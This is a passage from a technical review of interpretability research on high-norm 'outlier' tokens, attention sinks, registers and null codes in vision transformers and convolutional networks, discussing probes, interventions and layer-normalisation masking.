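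The query and key weights of ViT-CLIP are more tuned to the code than the value weights are, so the code is more likely to affect where attention goes than what it carries. This would fit an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention despite having little relevant content. But some of the similarities are positive and others negative, so they do not show whether a token with the code receives more or less attention. The weights alone also cannot show how much the output depends on the code.

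The comparison is simpler in ConvNeXt because its code is mostly one channel, which Robinson and colleagues call the null channel. They compared its weights with those of the 90 per cent of channels that contribute least to the code. MLP outputs feed the null channel in block after block, but ConvNeXt lacks the small group of specialised units found in ViT-CLIP. In the last three blocks, the null channel's 7 by 7 filter becomes sharply concentrated on its central weight, so it passes on each location's own value instead of blending it with the neighbours. The null channel also becomes the most active of the filtered channels. The code appears about a third of the way through the stage but dominates the input to later computation only at the end.

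### Layer normalisation as a mask

Robinson and colleagues propose that one job of the code in a transformer could be to shrink a token's other entries. Every attention and MLP step reads a normalised copy of the tokens. If a token has a single entry of 100, normalisation shrinks its ordinary entries from around ±1 to about ±0.27.

Suppose that dimension 200 indicates a furry texture, and that a hidden unit in the next MLP becomes active when this dimension is above 2. On the dog, dimension 200 is 3, normalisation hardly changes it, and the unit becomes active. A shaggy carpet behind the dog also produces a 3, but its token carries the null code, so normalisation reduces the 3 to about 0.8 and the unit stays inactive. The code thus masks the carpet without the network explicitly multiplying anything by a mask. It needs only a few dimensions, which leaves the others free to hold information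 about the image.

Robinson and colleagues illustrate the effect in layer 9 of ViT-CLIP, where one dimension had high values at some locations with the null code. Normalisation reduced those values, which made the values at locations on the object relatively higher. The arithmetic of normalisation guarantees some effect of this kind wherever one entry is extreme, but one dimension in one image is weak evidence that the network relies on it.

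Normalisation doesn't remove the extreme entry either. In the invented example, the 100 becomes about 27, far larger than any other entry in the token. Unless the next layer ignores that dimension, it receives a large, nearly constant input, which would make the code more of a bias than a mask.

Research on language models suggests how a network might avoid this. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, looked at the learned scale that multiplies each dimension after normalisation. For dimensions with extreme values, the scale was sometimes tiny, for example 0.006 where the average was about 1. A scale of 0.006 would turn the 27 into 0.16. The extreme value could then work as a mask, because it would shrink everything else in the token during normalisation and then be scaled down to almost nothing itself. Robinson and colleagues did not examine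 these scales in their vision networks. They found that query and key weights are tuned to the code, which suggests that it has other effects, and they consider masking to be only one of its likely uses.

In a further experiment, Qiu and colleagues replaced normalisation with a function that treats each entry separately, so that no entry could shrink the others. The largest activation in a model with two billion parameters fell from about 6,000 to 73, while the loss rose from 1.964 to 2.216. This suggests that the extreme values depend on normalisation. The rise in loss is harder to interpret because the altered model trained only at a much lower learning rate. Many of the extreme values in these language models also appear at nearly every token, so although they can adjust the scale of a token's other entries, they don't single out uninformative tokens. Singling out those tokens is the part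 of the masking account that matters most for vision.

The account also has a problem with coverage. If only some background tokens in ViT-CLIP carry the code, the mask leaves the rest of the background unchanged. ConvNeXt has much better coverage and also normalises the vector at each location, but after the 7 by 7 filter. The null channel is the largest after that filter only in the final blocks, so any strong masking could occur only there.

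Even a masked token keeps its information. Normalisation shrinks its ordinary entries by the same factor, so their relative differences remain, and the residual stream still holds the original values. A later layer with large enough weights could recover them.

### Other convolutional networks

The ConvNeXt result is the main reason to think that null codes are not peculiar to transformers. But ConvNeXt is a somewhat unusual convolutional network, because it is a ResNet modernised with design choices borrowed from transformers. No one seems to have replicated the result directly in another convolutional network, though three studies found something related.

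In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) measured kurtosis only in the final output of ResNet and transformer image encoders, which is one vector for the whole image. Many CLIP models, including ResNets, had values far above the neutral 3, while networks trained only on ImageNet labels stayed near 3. This shows that a convolutional network can produce very sparse vectors, but because each vector covers the whole image, it doesn't show that the sparsity has anything to do with backgrounds. The low values for ImageNet-trained networks also don't contradict the null code found in the ImageNet-trained ViT, because that code appeared in patch tokens at intermediate layers.

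Fahradyan and colleagues found extreme activations in a few channels of a ResNet18 trained on the small images of CIFAR-10. These activations grew gradually from layer to layer, whereas Robinson and colleagues describe an abrupt onset. In a small vision transformer from the same study, the extreme values were on the CLS token, which the null-code analysis left out. Evidently, a network can have extreme activations that are not on the background.

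Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) reported the closest parallel before the null code was described, in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*. They studied ResNets that were large for the amount of training data. In these networks, a small group of images produced activations far larger than the rest. These activations pointed in similar directions and determined the first principal component across many consecutive layers. The images also had similar backgrounds, which were blue for one 164-layer ResNet and white for a second trained from a different random initialization.

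Each network was responding to a particular colour, a very simple image feature, although the results so far resemble a null code for whole images instead of patches. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith took the top left pixel of each of these images and filled an entire image with its colour. Solid blue images activated the first network even more strongly than the originals had, while solid white images activated it much less. The second network showed the opposite pattern. Randomly altering the colours during training weakened the effect.

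A large, shared, background-related direction that matches the first principal component can therefore come from an ordinary feature. Robinson and colleagues' code is unlikely to be a colour detector, since it appears on many different backgrounds, but they did not test solid colours. They describe the regions where it appears as backgrounds and "large homogeneous patches of texture", and homogeneous texture is also an image feature.

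### Is background a feature?

The code is called a "null code" because it appears in regions that look uninformative, and because it appears in every image and at many positions. Robinson and colleagues take the second observation to show that the code is independent of specific features.

Robinson and colleagues judged the first point by looking at the images. COCO includes outlines of many of its objects, so they could have counted how often the code falls outside those outlines. That would only have shown that the code appears mostly in backgrounds, which can be informative. Testing whether a region is diagnostic requires covering it and checking whether the network's output changes. They did not do this, nor did they remove the code to see what the network does without it. "Non-diagnostic for the object class" is also an odd standard for ViT-CLIP, because it learned from captions, which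 often mention the beach or the snow.

The second point is even weaker. A good dog detector responds to dogs of every colour at every position, and nobody concludes from this that it is independent of image features. A background detector would likewise respond to grass, sky and walls. A code that does not vary with colour and texture is abstract, but "background" may simply be an abstract feature. It is a property of the picture, and people can label it about as easily as dogs.

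A null code differs from a background detector in what causes it, so the distinction is more than a matter of how broadly "feature" is defined. A background detector needs evidence of background, such as blur, smoothness or a surface that continues behind an object. A null code in the stricter sense would be a default state that appears wherever evidence of useful content is missing. The published descriptions differ slightly on this point. The paper's own abstract suggests that null codes indicate "the absence of features", while the abstract for Robinson and colleagues' paper in the proceedings' online record refers to "the absence of relevant features". The second wording is easier to defend, since a sky has colour and brightness whether or not they help to identify a bird. It also makes the code depend on the task.

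On typical photographs, a detector of uniform texture would produce much the same maps as a null code, because backgrounds tend to be smoother than objects. To tell the explanations apart, one needs images in which uniformity, background and usefulness do not coincide. ImageNet helps here because some of its classes, such as velvet, are textures that can fill a whole picture. The explanations predict the following for whether the code appears:

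| Region | Detector of uniform texture | Detector of background | Code for regions that do not help the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded bookshelf behind a dog | No | Yes | Yes |
| Velvet filling the picture, with "velvet" as a class | Yes | No | No |
| Lawn behind a dog, in a network trained to name places | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row requires a second network, but it would test most directly whether "non-diagnostic" is the right description. If the code marks regions that don't help with the task, changing the task should change which regions it marks.

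Showing that a code depends on an absence also requires changing the image. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images with the highest activation and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. The patch was either random or one they had chosen because it activated the channel least.

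| Network | Mean activation, no patch | With a random patch | With the selected patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

In the two convolutional networks, the selected patches removed most of the activation, while random patches removed little. The difference was smaller in the transformer. Hesse and colleagues also tested an older method, which labels a unit "not X" when its active regions do not overlap with X. For units labeled this way, pasting X into the image had practically no more effect than pasting a random patch. In VGG19, these channels' mean activation was 2.53 with a random patch and 2.51 with X. The evidence that null codes indicate missing features has the same weakness. The codes appear where there are no objects, but nobody has shown that adding an object part suppresses them.

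One could run the same test on a null code by pasting a dog's ear onto grass where the code appears. The control would be the same ear with its pixels scrambled, which is just as busy but unrecognisable. A detector of uniform texture should switch off in both cases, but a code for the absence of object features should switch off only for the intact ear.

The result might well fall in between. Hesse and colleagues trained a tiny network to decide whether an image contained a green pixel. Its output for "no green pixel" had a negative weight on green and positive weights on red and blue, so it depended on the presence of red and blue as well as the absence of green. A null code could similarly become stronger with smooth texture and weaker with object parts. Both patches would then reduce it, but the intact ear would reduce it more.

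## Decoding tests: what the background tokens still contain

Linear probes suggest that tokens can hold substantial information about a particular photograph even when they look almost the same in every photograph. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's frozen activations to predict a property such as the class of the image. If it does well on new images, the activations must contain that information in some form. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) trained such probes on high-norm tokens. The probes predicted a token's position and pixels less accurately from these tokens than from ordinary ones, but they predicted the class of the whole image more accurately.

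### Where the long vectors appear

DINO, a transformer trained on images without labels, has clean attention maps, and the LOST method uses its features to find objects without supervision. Darcet and colleagues started from the observation that LOST worked poorly with DINOv2, DINO's stronger successor. DINOv2's attention maps had bright spots in the background, and the tokens at those spots had norms about ten times larger than the others. In the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers, most patch tokens had an output norm below 100, and a separate group had much higher norms. A cutoff of 150 selected 2.37 per cent of the tokens.

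The high-norm tokens became distinct around layer 15, and only after about a third of training. Of six model sizes, only the three largest had them. Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours right after the patch embedding, before any attention step, and found that high-norm tokens tended to appear on patches that closely resembled their neighbours. This comparison is firmer evidence than judging by eye which patches are background, though a patch that resembles its neighbours can still be useful for the task.

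Where outliers appear depends on more than image content. Darcet and colleagues counted outliers by position in the official DINOv2 model and found vertical stripes, which they traced to training code that shrank a 16 by 16 grid of position embeddings to 7 by 7 without smoothing. The stripes disappeared in models trained with smoothing, but outliers were still more common near the border, where photographs mostly show background.

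### Three probes

The position probe predicted each token's place in the grid. It was right for 41.7 per cent of ordinary tokens, with an average error of 0.79 grid steps, and for 22.8 per cent of high-norm tokens, with an average error of 5.09. A probe that reconstructed the patch's pixels also did worse on high-norm tokens, with an error of 25.2 compared with 18.4 for ordinary ones.

For the class test, Darcet and colleagues picked one token at random from each image, either ordinary or high-norm, and trained a classifier on these tokens. They did this for 14 datasets, six of which appear below (accuracy in per cent).

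| Dataset | CLS token | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 86.0 | 65.8 | 69.0 |
| Places205 | 66.4 | 53.1 | 55.1 |
| Aircraft | 87.3 | 17.1 | 79.1 |
| Cars | 91.5 | 10.8 | 85.2 |
| Birds (CUB) | 91.3 | 18.6 | 84.9 |
| Pets | 96.9 | 47.8 | 94.1 |

The aircraft result is the most telling. A patch of sky does not show which model of aircraft is in front of it, so that information must have reached the token through attention. At least in DINOv2, the outlier tokens therefore contain information from beyond their own patches. On ImageNet their advantage is only about three points, partly because ordinary tokens also do well. A classifier given one random patch token picks the right class out of a thousand two times in three, so global information is evidently not confined to the outliers.

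The evidence that high-norm tokens lose local content is weaker than it looks. Darcet and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each kind of token for the class test, but for position and pixels they seem to have trained one probe on all patch tokens and compared its results on the two groups. Such a probe learns almost entirely from ordinary tokens, which make up about 98 per cent of the data. It could fail on high-norm tokens because they store position differently, or because their large entries distort its predictions. A probe trained only on high-norm tokens would be a fairer test.

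### Giving the network somewhere else to put them

Darcet and colleagues suggest that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant tokens and use them to "store, process and retrieve global information". If so, the network should stop using image patches this way once it has other tokens for the purpose. They added a few learnable tokens, called registers, to the input. Registers belong to no patch, and the model discards them at the end. They trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DeiT-III (a classifier trained on labels) from scratch, with and without registers.

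The high-norm patch tokens disappeared in all three models. In DINOv2, all the high-norm tokens were now registers. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts, and the usual choice of four adds less than 2 per cent to the computation. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes this as moving the sink to a controlled place, not removing it. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* later achieved a similar result without retraining.

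Class information also moved to the register. With no register, a DINOv2 model's outliers predicted the type of aircraft with 73.3 per cent accuracy. With one register, there were no outliers, and the register scored 71.1 per cent. Ordinary patch tokens stayed at about 15 per cent, and their scores for position and pixels hardly changed. This is probably the best evidence for the storage account, because a token that started with no image content took on both the great length and the class information of the outliers.

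The practical gains varied. DINOv2 improved slightly on ImageNet, from 84.3 to 84.8 per cent, and by 1.3 points on a segmentation benchmark. With LOST, DINOv2 correctly located an object in 55.4 per cent of images on one dataset, up from 35.3 but still below the original DINO's 61.9. DeiT-III also improved a lot with LOST, but OpenCLIP did slightly worse.

### Which findings carried over to other models

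Most of the detailed analysis in Darcet and colleagues' paper concerns one very large model, DINOv2-G. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeats the analysis on that model and five others. Three of the five are also plain vision transformers. The other two, Swin-S and PVT-b2, are hierarchical transformers, which reduce the grid in stages, as convolutional networks do. They have no CLS token, so for them the "whole image" column uses the average of their patch tokens. Accuracies are percentages, and lower pixel error is better.

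| Model | Position: ordinary | Position: outlier | Pixel error: ordinary | Pixel error: outlier | Class: ordinary | Class: outlier | Class: whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 45.5 | 7.6 | 337 | 926 | 50.0 | 68.3 | 81.6 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8 | 8.2 | 573 | 984 | 59.2 | 69.5 | 75.8 |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5 | 7.1 | 801 | 1,506 | 69.2 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| DINOv2-S | 28.1 | 19.2 | 383 | 522 | 55.6 | 57.0 | 74.8 |
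| Swin-S | 19.4 | 13.4 | 3,945 | 3,687 | 74.1 | 76.2 | 82.0 |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8 | 100.0 | 3,826 | 5,132 | 69.3 | 63.5 | 80.9 |

The original findings held for DINOv2-G and were stronger than before. The class result also held for OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, where outliers scored about ten points higher than ordinary tokens.

The position result carried over less well. Baxevanakis and colleagues count OpenCLIP-B as support for it, but the probe predicted exact position, the measure they say they prioritise, more accurately from its outliers than from its ordinary tokens. The average error was much larger for outliers, at 6.38 grid steps compared with 3.87. Always guessing the centre of the image would give an average error of 5.35 over the whole grid. The probe could have learned only which squares outliers favour, which would make it exactly right occasionally and far off the rest of the time.

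The 7.6 per cent accuracy for DINOv2-G is still well above chance. For this model, always guessing the centre gives an average error of 14.15 steps, which implies a grid of 37 by 37, or 1,369 squares. Choosing a square at random would be right 0.07 per cent of the time. High-norm tokens in DINOv2-G therefore seem to lose most, but not all, of their position information.

Baxevanakis and colleagues corrected two other claims. They found high-norm tokens in models with fewer than 300 million parameters, and those in OpenCLIP-B had higher norms than those in the much larger OpenCLIP-H. (The original paper had already mentioned outliers in base-size OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models, so its size threshold described DINOv2.) They also showed that artifacts and high-norm tokens are distinct. DINOv2-L has a token that dominates the attention map without having an unusually high norm. The two are easy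 to confuse in DINOv2-G, where the attention map and the map of token norms look nearly identical.

Another problem is that Baxevanakis and colleagues define outliers as the longest 2 per cent of tokens in each model, so even a model with no separate group of long tokens has outliers. DINOv2-S is such a model, and they included it for contrast. As expected, its "outliers" were hardly better than its other tokens at predicting the class.

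In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the 2.37 per cent of tokens with the highest norms in layer 8 of DINOv2-small. They concluded that outliers carry texture and background structure, not global content. However, DINOv2-small appears to have no real outliers, so the result is weak evidence about high-norm tokens in other models. They also labelled each dictionary entry using captions of the patches that activate it most, which makes the labels partly circular. If the selected tokens mostly sit on background, the captions will mention background whatever else the tokens contain.

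### A perfect score for position

The hierarchical models do not follow this pattern. In Swin-S, outliers were slightly better than ordinary tokens for predicting pixels and class, but worse for predicting exact position. In PVT-b2, they were worse for pixels and class, but the probe predicted their position correctly every time.

Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute the perfect score to PVT's design, which includes convolutions that mix neighbouring locations in every block. But this mixing should also help ordinary tokens, which scored only 37.8 per cent. The researchers also found that accuracy rises steadily with token length, and suggest that PVT may use long tokens to preserve coarse spatial structure.

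The perfect score may have a simpler explanation. PVT-b2's final grid has only 7 by 7 squares, and 2 per cent of 49 is about one token per image. If the longest token is nearly always in the same square, the probe only has to learn one answer. Counting the outliers in each square would settle this. If so, the perfect score would show that a particular position in the grid makes a token long, not that long tokens encode their positions precisely.

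Such an effect is plausible in a network with convolutions, because convolutional networks are known to encode position regardless of the image. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, froze two ImageNet classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet-152, and trained a small decoder on their feature maps to produce the same target for every image, such as a ramp that rises from left to right. The decoder was a single 3 by 3 convolution without padding. It applied the same weights everywhere, so it could not work out positions by itself.

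The reader's output had a rank correlation with the ramp of 0.01 on raw photographs, 0.74 on VGG features and 0.93 on ResNet features. On plain white images, where every patch is identical, the correlations rose to 0.87 for VGG features and 0.99 for ResNet features, so the signal there cannot have come from image content.

The main source seems to be zero padding. A filter at the edge of the grid needs values from beyond the edge, which most networks set to zero. On a white image, a filter computes the same number everywhere in the interior, but a different number at the edge, where part of its window is zero. Each later layer passes this difference one step further inwards, and after enough layers it can reach the centre. When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from VGG16, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.38. The network had learned its weights with padding, so removing it may have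 disrupted other things as well. The reverse test, adding zeros around the input to the reader itself, avoids this problem. One ring of zeros raised the reader's score on raw photographs from 0.01 to 0.27, and two rings raised it to 0.40.

Later work supports the role of padding. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) compared common types of padding and found that zero padding encodes the most absolute position. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) found that some position information survives even when each channel is averaged over the whole grid, as in the last step of many classifiers. The network encodes position in the channels, so the averages still depend on where things were.

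A position code is a second kind of signal that does not describe the picture. Unlike a null code, it varies across the grid. A pure position code would be the same for every image, but real networks mix position with image content. Islam and colleagues found that the reader made its largest errors on things like faces, cats and aeroplanes, and concluded that the same features encode both what is present and where.

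### How nearly identical tokens can identify an image

In ViT-CLIP, Robinson and colleagues found a mean correlation of 0.996 between the sparsest tokens of different images. Yet in OpenCLIP-B, which also learned from images and captions, a probe can identify the class of an image from a single high-norm token 69.5 per cent of the time. These results seem to contradict each other, because it is unclear how tokens that are almost the same could show which of a thousand classes an image belongs to.

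Suppose that each of these tokens is a sum $x = c + r$, where $c$ is the same in every image and $r$ is a remainder that varies independently from image to image. If the entries of $c$ have variance $\sigma_c^2$ and those of $r$ have variance $\sigma_r^2$, the expected correlation between two tokens is about

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_r^2}.$$

A correlation of 0.996 means that the remainder accounts for 0.4 per cent of the variance. It would account for 2.1 per cent in CCT and 7.3 per cent in ViT.

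Variance is a squared quantity, so a remainder with that small a share of it would have entries about 6 per cent as large as those of the shared pattern. If the whole token is ten times longer than an ordinary one, as in DINOv2, the remainder is about 0.6 times as long as an ordinary token. A vector of 768 entries of that size could easily hold a class label, which takes about ten bits.

A linear probe can also ignore the shared pattern entirely. It multiplies the token by weights $w$ and adds a constant $b$:

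$$w^\top x + b = w^\top r + (w^\top c + b).$$

The part in brackets is the same for every image, so training can adjust $b$ to cancel it. The size of $c$ therefore doesn't affect what the probe can decode. Correlation and decoding accuracy measure different things, and both can be high at once.

This is an inference, because Robinson and colleagues trained no probes and the class accuracies come from other networks. The remaining 0.4 per cent might also contain nothing about the class. The inference would be easy to test by averaging the high-norm tokens over many images, subtracting the average from each token, and training a probe on what is left. If the inference is right, accuracy should hardly change. With only the shared pattern and its strength in each token, accuracy should drop to nearly nothing, because a single number per token cannot distinguish many classes.

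Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) drew the opposite conclusion from similar measurements in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*. They studied the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5, a language model that takes images as input. They averaged the high-norm tokens for each of 1,000 images and compared the averages. The cosine similarity was always above 0.99, which they take as a sign that the tokens are redundant rather than informative about the image. That doesn't follow, because by the arithmetic above, a similarity of 0.99 still leaves room for a remainder of about 1 per cent.

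*To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) reports that these tokens do have content. It blocked attention to the visual tokens so that they could not exchange information, then used a language model to translate individual tokens into words. The high-norm tokens translated into coarse, high-level descriptions of the scene. Both papers may be right, if one measured $c$ and the other $r$.

The same applies to the view that extreme activations act as a bias. *Attention Sink in Transformers* lists this view among the main explanations because the activations stay largely constant across inputs. Attention heads could use the constant part of a token as a bias while the rest stores something about the image. "Empty", "bias" and "storage" may therefore describe different parts of the same vector.

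### Whether the network reads what the probe reads

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. The probes support Darcet and colleagues' hypothesis that the network stores information in background tokens, but provide no direct evidence that it processes or retrieves information there.

The probes read tokens at the output, after the last attention step, when information in them can no longer reach other tokens. Class information found there might be left over from an earlier stage where it was used. It might also be a by-product of attention, since a background token with little content of its own could accumulate an average of what is elsewhere in the image, whether or not any later step needs it. Probing every layer would show when the information arrives, but not whether anything depends on it.

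Layer normalisation also makes the remainder harder for the network to read. In the 0.996 example, the remainder would have entries of about 0.06 after normalisation, compared with about 1 in an ordinary token. The probe can compensate with large weights, but the network applies the same weights to every token. Weights large enough to read the remainder would therefore produce responses about sixteen times stronger for ordinary tokens, unless the remainder uses dimensions where ordinary tokens have small values.

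Some details also suggest that attention takes little from these tokens, at least in models trained with captions. In OpenCLIP, Darcet and colleagues noticed that the background spots were clearly visible in maps of the keys and queries but not of the values, which are what attention passes on. They tentatively suggested that the value step maps the outliers to roughly zero. That would also explain why registers did not help OpenCLIP with LOST, which they ran on that model's values. Robinson and colleagues' finding that ViT-CLIP's query and key weights are more tuned to the null code than its value weights is consistent with this. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that the tokens that end up long in OpenCLIP-B have unusually short values in the last block, but they saw no consistent pattern across models.

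Retrieval is still possible. The maps mostly reflect the large shared pattern, and the value step could discard that pattern while passing on the remainder. This would be a sensible way to keep a constant out of the network's results, but the present evidence doesn't show that it happens.

Registers offer a partial check, because they seem to take over the role of high-norm tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained new classifiers on DINOv2 models with four registers. The base model reached 85.07 per cent on ImageNet with the CLS token and the average patch token as input, and 84.92 per cent with the registers added. The results for the small and large models were just as close. The CLS token and patches apparently already contain whatever class information the registers hold, though the registers could have helped to put it there.

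Probes can also mislead by missing information that is present. When Islam and colleagues predicted position from VGG features, a one-layer probe reached a correlation of 0.74 and a three-layer probe reached 0.83. The three-layer probe reached only 0.06 on raw photographs, so its higher score on VGG features came from position information already in them. The low position scores of high-norm tokens are therefore a lower limit on the position information they contain, and a more flexible probe might raise those scores.

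Passing tokens to a network's own classification head comes closer to testing what the network uses than training a new probe does. *Norm or Direction?* (2026) did this with two non-transformer vision models, MambaOut and VMamba, keeping only the 5, 10 or 20 per cent of tokens with the highest norms. MambaOut was most accurate with the fewest tokens, so its head can identify the class from the highest-norm tokens. VMamba became more accurate as more tokens were included, which suggests that its class information is spread more widely. New linear probes gave similar results. This test works because the head takes patch tokens as input. In a transformer that classifies from the CLS token alone, one has to change or remove the high-norm tokens to find out whether they affect the answer.

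Fan and colleagues removed the high-norm tokens from the input to LLaVA-1.5's language model, and its average score over several groups of benchmarks went from 52.7 to 52.8. The language model evidently did not need those tokens as long as it had the others. But the researchers removed them only after the image encoder had finished, so the test does not show whether the encoder needed them to produce the others.

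## Interventions: moving, fixing and deleting the codes

Researchers can test whether a network uses its high-norm tokens by changing them while the network processes an image and checking whether the output changes. Jiang, Dravid, Efros and Gandelsman did this in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, starting from the few hidden units that create these tokens.

### Finding the register neurons

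Jiang and colleagues ran 1,000 ImageNet photographs through their main model, OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, and recorded the largest patch-token norm after every attention and MLP step. Outliers first appeared after the MLP of layer 6, and the CLS token began to attend strongly to a single patch only after that. So the MLP seems to raise a token's norm first, and attention follows.

They then compared the activations of the layer-6 MLP units on two patches per image, the one with the longest token and a random ordinary one. On the outlier patch, most units were close to zero, and fewer than ten were consistently high. These few units were active at all of an image's outliers, not just the longest.

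A short algorithm finds such units automatically. For each image $i$, let $O_i$ be the set of positions where the token's norm exceeds a threshold, and let $a_{\ell,n}(i,p)$ be the activation of unit $n$ in layer $\ell$ at position $p$. Over $M$ images, each unit gets the score

$$s_{\ell,n} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{p\in O_i} a_{\ell,n}(i,p),$$

and the units with the highest scores are the register neurons. For OpenCLIP, Jiang and colleagues used a norm threshold of 75, searched the layers up to layer 5 and kept ten units. For DINOv2 ViT-L/14 they used a threshold of 150, searched up to layer 17 and kept 45.

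The score alone is weak evidence that these units matter, because it would also pick out a unit that is high on every patch or one that accompanies the outliers without causing them. The stronger evidence comes from experiments that change the units.

### Moving an outlier

To move an outlier, Jiang and colleagues took each register neuron's highest activation anywhere in the image, copied it to a chosen patch and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch's token then became very long and drew the CLS token's attention, while the other patches stayed ordinary. This worked on random patches in OpenCLIP and DINOv2, and the researchers could also arrange outliers in the shape of a heart.

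Doing the same to an equal number of random units in each layer had little effect. Giving the random units the high values of the register neurons did not help either. High activation is therefore not enough, and the direction of a unit's output weights also matters. In layer 5 of OpenCLIP, the output weights of the register neurons, unlike those of random units, are large in the same few dimensions, such as 579 and 408. Massive activations also occur in a few fixed dimensions.

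Jiang and colleagues conclude that register neurons have an "image-independent role" and that one cannot find them by correlating their activations with image features. The experiment supports the first claim if "role" means effect, since the neurons make a long token on whatever patch they are active. The second claim seems too strong. In an unmodified network the image still determines where the neurons become active, and outliers tend to fall on patches that resemble their neighbours, so the activations should correlate at least somewhat with plain background. A unit can respond to a property of the image and still use that response for something other than describing the property.

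### A blank token outside the image

Jiang and colleagues also moved the register neurons' activations from the patches to an extra input token whose entries were all set to zero. They call this token a test-time register because it needs no retraining, unlike the trained registers of Darcet and colleagues. The outliers disappeared from the image, and the new token had their length and received the attention that had gone to them. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) later used the method with 50 register neurons in DINOv2-L/14, where attention from the CLS token to the register reached 0.75.

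The move did not reduce accuracy. On zero-shot ImageNet classification, which compares the image's vector with vectors for the written class names, OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 stayed at 71.3 per cent and the larger ViT-L/14 stayed at 76.4 per cent. This test is stricter than a linear probe, because a probe trains a new classifier that could adapt to altered vectors.

The positions of the outliers depend on the image, so later layers could in principle use them to locate the background. A test-time register is in the same slot for every image, which removes that information. Accuracy does not change, so these classifications apparently do not depend on it.

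Clearing the outliers from the image also helped with some tasks that use individual patches or attention maps:

- Object discovery with LOST improved by about 20 points on two of three datasets for DINOv2, almost to the level of trained registers. For OpenCLIP it barely changed.
- Segmenting objects from the CLS token's attention map improved clearly for OpenCLIP and slightly for DINOv2 by the overlap measure, although OpenCLIP labelled slightly fewer pixels correctly.
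- A language model that takes images as input kept its average benchmark score, even though it never received the register itself.

Jiang and colleagues also trained linear probes on different tokens of DINOv2 ViT-L/14. The probes' ImageNet accuracies were:

| Token | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| CLS token | 85.6% |
| Outlier patch | 84.5% |
| Test-time register | 84.5% |
| Trained register (in a separately trained model) | 83.1% |
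| Central patch | 73.3% |

The test-time register thus holds about as much class information as the outliers it replaces, although it started blank. Starting it with random values or the average patch instead changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

The starting values may matter so little because a token dominated by a constant pattern has nearly the same query in every image. Its attention heads would then weight the other tokens by nearly the same criteria each time and collect a fixed kind of summary from them, like the CLS token, which also starts from the same vector in every image. This explanation doesn't require a purpose-built memory, but no experiment here tests it directly.

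### Putting outliers on top of text

CLIP is vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which a word written on an object makes the model name the word instead of the object. Jiang and colleagues located the largest piece of text in each of about 1,000 such images and moved the outliers onto it. This reduced the attacks' success rate from about half the images to fewer than one in ten. Replacing the text with the average pixel colour worked equally well.

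So an outlier can suppress what its patch contributes to the answer. This is the best evidence so far for something like the masking that Robinson and colleagues proposed. It does not show that layer normalisation does the masking, or that the network uses outliers as a mask in normal operation, when they mostly fall on patches with little information to suppress. The intervention also removes outliers from their usual places, so a useful control would be to move the same number onto patches without text.

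### Setting the values to zero

Moving the activity is harmless, but deleting it lowers accuracy. When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to zero everywhere, zero-shot accuracy fell by about a fifth, from 71.3 to 55.6 per cent.

Sun, Chen, Kolter and Liu had found something similar in the vision experiments of *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In CLIP ViT-L, massive activations first appear in layer 13. Setting the two largest to zero there lowered zero-shot ImageNet accuracy from 75.5 to 59.8 per cent.

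Setting a normally enormous entry to zero would harm the network even if that entry had been the same in every image, so the harm does not show that the deleted values held important information about the image. Suppose that the CLS token gives 75 per cent of its attention to one long token. If the deletion reduces that share to zero, the softmax redistributes it and every other token's weight grows fourfold. The head then passes on far more material from the patches than later layers received in training. Within the long token, layer normalisation similarly makes the ordinary entries come out several times larger.

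### Fixing the values at their mean

A better test of whether a value carries information about the image is to replace it with its average over many images. The network then receives a value of the usual size that no longer varies with the image. When Sun and colleagues set the same two activations in CLIP ViT-L to their means, accuracy stayed at 75.5 per cent. They conclude that massive activations are "fixed but crucial biases", like the constant $b$ in a linear layer $Wx + b$.

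This is convincing evidence about the massive activations themselves, but much weaker evidence about the token that contains them. Each CLIP ViT-L token has 1,024 entries, and the experiment changed only two. It therefore held the massive activations constant but kept nearly all of the token's image-specific content, where the probes presumably find the class.

Sun and colleagues went further in an experiment on DINOv2 models with four trained registers. At the output of every layer, they replaced every entry of every register with its mean over 10,000 ImageNet training images, so no information about the current image could pass from one layer to the next through a register. Accuracy hardly changed in any of the four model sizes. They got the same result with masked autoencoders, which are vision transformers that learn by reconstructing hidden parts of images. In these models, an unused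 extra token acts as a register.

Jiang and colleagues did something comparable for OpenCLIP, which had no trained registers. They zeroed the register neurons and gave each attention head a fixed extra key $\mathbf{k}'$ and value $\mathbf{v}'$:

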